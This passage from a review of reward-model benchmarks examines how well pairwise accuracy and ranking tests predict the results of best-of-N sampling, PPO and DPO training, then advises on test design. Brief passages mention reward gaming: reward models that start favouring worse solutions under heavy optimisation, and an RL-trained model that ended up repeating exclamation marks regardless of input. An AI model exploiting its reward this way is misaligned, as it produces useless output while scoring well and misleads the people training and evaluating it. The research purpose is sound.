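Both ranking metrics did better than pairwise accuracy, but by margins about as large as the uncertainty in the figures (0.02 to 0.05). Accuracy on the original RewardBench pairs predicted best-of-N results better than any of these three metrics, at 0.75. The choice of test answers can therefore matter more than the choice of metric.

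In another comparison, with the total number of answers fixed, having more answers to each of fewer questions was generally better than having two answers to each of many. With the number of human comparisons fixed instead, the advantage held for best-of-N but not clearly for PPO.

Kim and colleagues report a much larger difference. They describe RewardMATH scores as strongly correlated with the results of the optimised models, and scores on RewardBench's maths pairs as almost uncorrelated with them. Models that scored well on RewardMATH also remained more reliable when the language model was optimised harder, whereas some of the top models on RewardBench soon began to reward worse solutions. RewardMATH changed both the number and the style of the solutions, and Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement to both changes, based on their own analysis. The evidence covers only maths.

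*RMB* provides similar evidence for general questions. Zhou and colleagues had each reward model choose the best of five answers to questions from other benchmarks, then compared the resulting order of the models with their order on *RMB*. *RMB*'s lists generally predicted the first order better than its pairs did, and RewardBench predicted it poorly. But this check left out language-model judges, and *RMB*'s leaderboard has only eight other reward models. The check also involved no training, so it supports lists only as a test for best-of-N sampling.

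Malik and colleagues used the largest sample, having 113 reward models each choose from 16 answers on seven sets of tasks. The results had an impressive correlation of 0.87 with scores on *RewardBench 2*, though many of the models were variants that the researchers had trained themselves, and a wide range of quality makes a high correlation easier to obtain. The Focus part of the benchmark correlated less with the results than the other parts did, apart from Ties. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a matching task among the seven sets, but it would also be expected if the 16 answers were nearly always on topic.

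*RewardBench 2* reports much less encouraging results for PPO, based on training the same chatbot with 17 reward models. Very low benchmark scores did give some warning of poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good chatbots. It mattered more whether the reward model and the chatbot came from the same base model. When they didn't, even a reward model with a top score often brought no improvement.

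### Evidence for plain pairwise accuracy

Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to prepare training data for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they then trained with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, cast 12,190 votes on the results. The simplest measure of the reward models, accuracy on pairs of answers that people had previously compared, best predicted those votes. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes.

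They also used lists of 32 answers to questions with checkable solutions. The share of right-wrong pairs in which a reward model scored the right answer higher predicted the votes better than the quality of its top choice did. This may be because of how they built the training data. For each question, they used the reward model's top answer as the preferred one and an answer from a random place in its ranking as the rejected one. The whole order therefore affected the training, and testing only the top choice doesn't measure most of that order.

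With only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Four of the nine trained chatbots also scored slightly lower than the untrained one, so the tests largely had to predict which reward models would fail to improve the chatbot.

Ma and colleagues used only six reward models for *Personalized RewardBench*. Each pair contains two good answers, one of which ignores what the particular user wants. The NDCG scores of 0.93 for PPO and 0.92 for best-of-16 make the benchmark look like a much better predictor than the Spearman correlations do.

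Most of the disagreement comes from one model, InternLM2-1.8B, which came last on the benchmark but second in both uses. Without it, the Spearman correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90. With only six models, a result that depends this heavily on one of them does not yet support a general conclusion about benchmarks. Ma and colleagues give narrow confidence intervals for each model's accuracy, but testing more questions cannot make up for having so few models.

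Results for the two larger InternLM2 models are more consistent. The 7-billion-parameter version led to better chatbots than the 20-billion-parameter one in both Frick's and Ma's experiments, and it also scored higher on *RMB* and *Personalized RewardBench*. However, the 20-billion-parameter version scored higher on Frick and colleagues' pairs with checkable answers, 63% to 60%.

If a judge explains its verdicts, the explanations may be worth testing too. *R-Align* (2026) found that accuracy alone was only weakly related to RLHF results, while a score that also required sound reasoning had correlations with those results between 0.92 and 0.96. However, the comparison included models trained with the paper's own method for improving that reasoning.

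### Choosing a test for a given use

Negatives taken from related questions suit tests of systems that choose from a pool of existing answers. A company's help desk might store thousands of replies, and a customer's question will bring up many that answer a slightly different question. The reward model has to reject these, however well written they are. Long lists are appropriate because the real pool is large. MRR fits if the system shows one reply, and NDCG fits if it shows several.

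For best-of-N sampling, the negatives should be wrong or weaker answers to the same question, and best-of-N accuracy is the natural measure. The test can use fewer candidates than the system will, since four-answer lists predicted best-of-16 results well. The answers also don't have to come from the same chatbot, because Wen and colleagues found that using the same one did not consistently improve the predictions.

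A test of a reward model meant for training should also use negatives from the same question, but stronger ones. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, pairs of a very good answer and a middling one best predicted PPO results, while pairs of a middling answer and a poor one were better for predicting best-of-N results. They suggest that PPO pushes the chatbot further towards high-scoring answers, so the reward model's judgement at the top of the range matters more. The test should also include questions with several right answers, as Ties does, and report pairwise accuracy over the whole list alongside the first-place rate.

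A trial training run is still worthwhile because training can produce answers unlike any in the test. In one reinforcement learning run by Yang and colleagues, the model ended up repeating exclamation marks whatever the input. Testing a reward model on plausible wrong answers would not show whether it scores such output highly.
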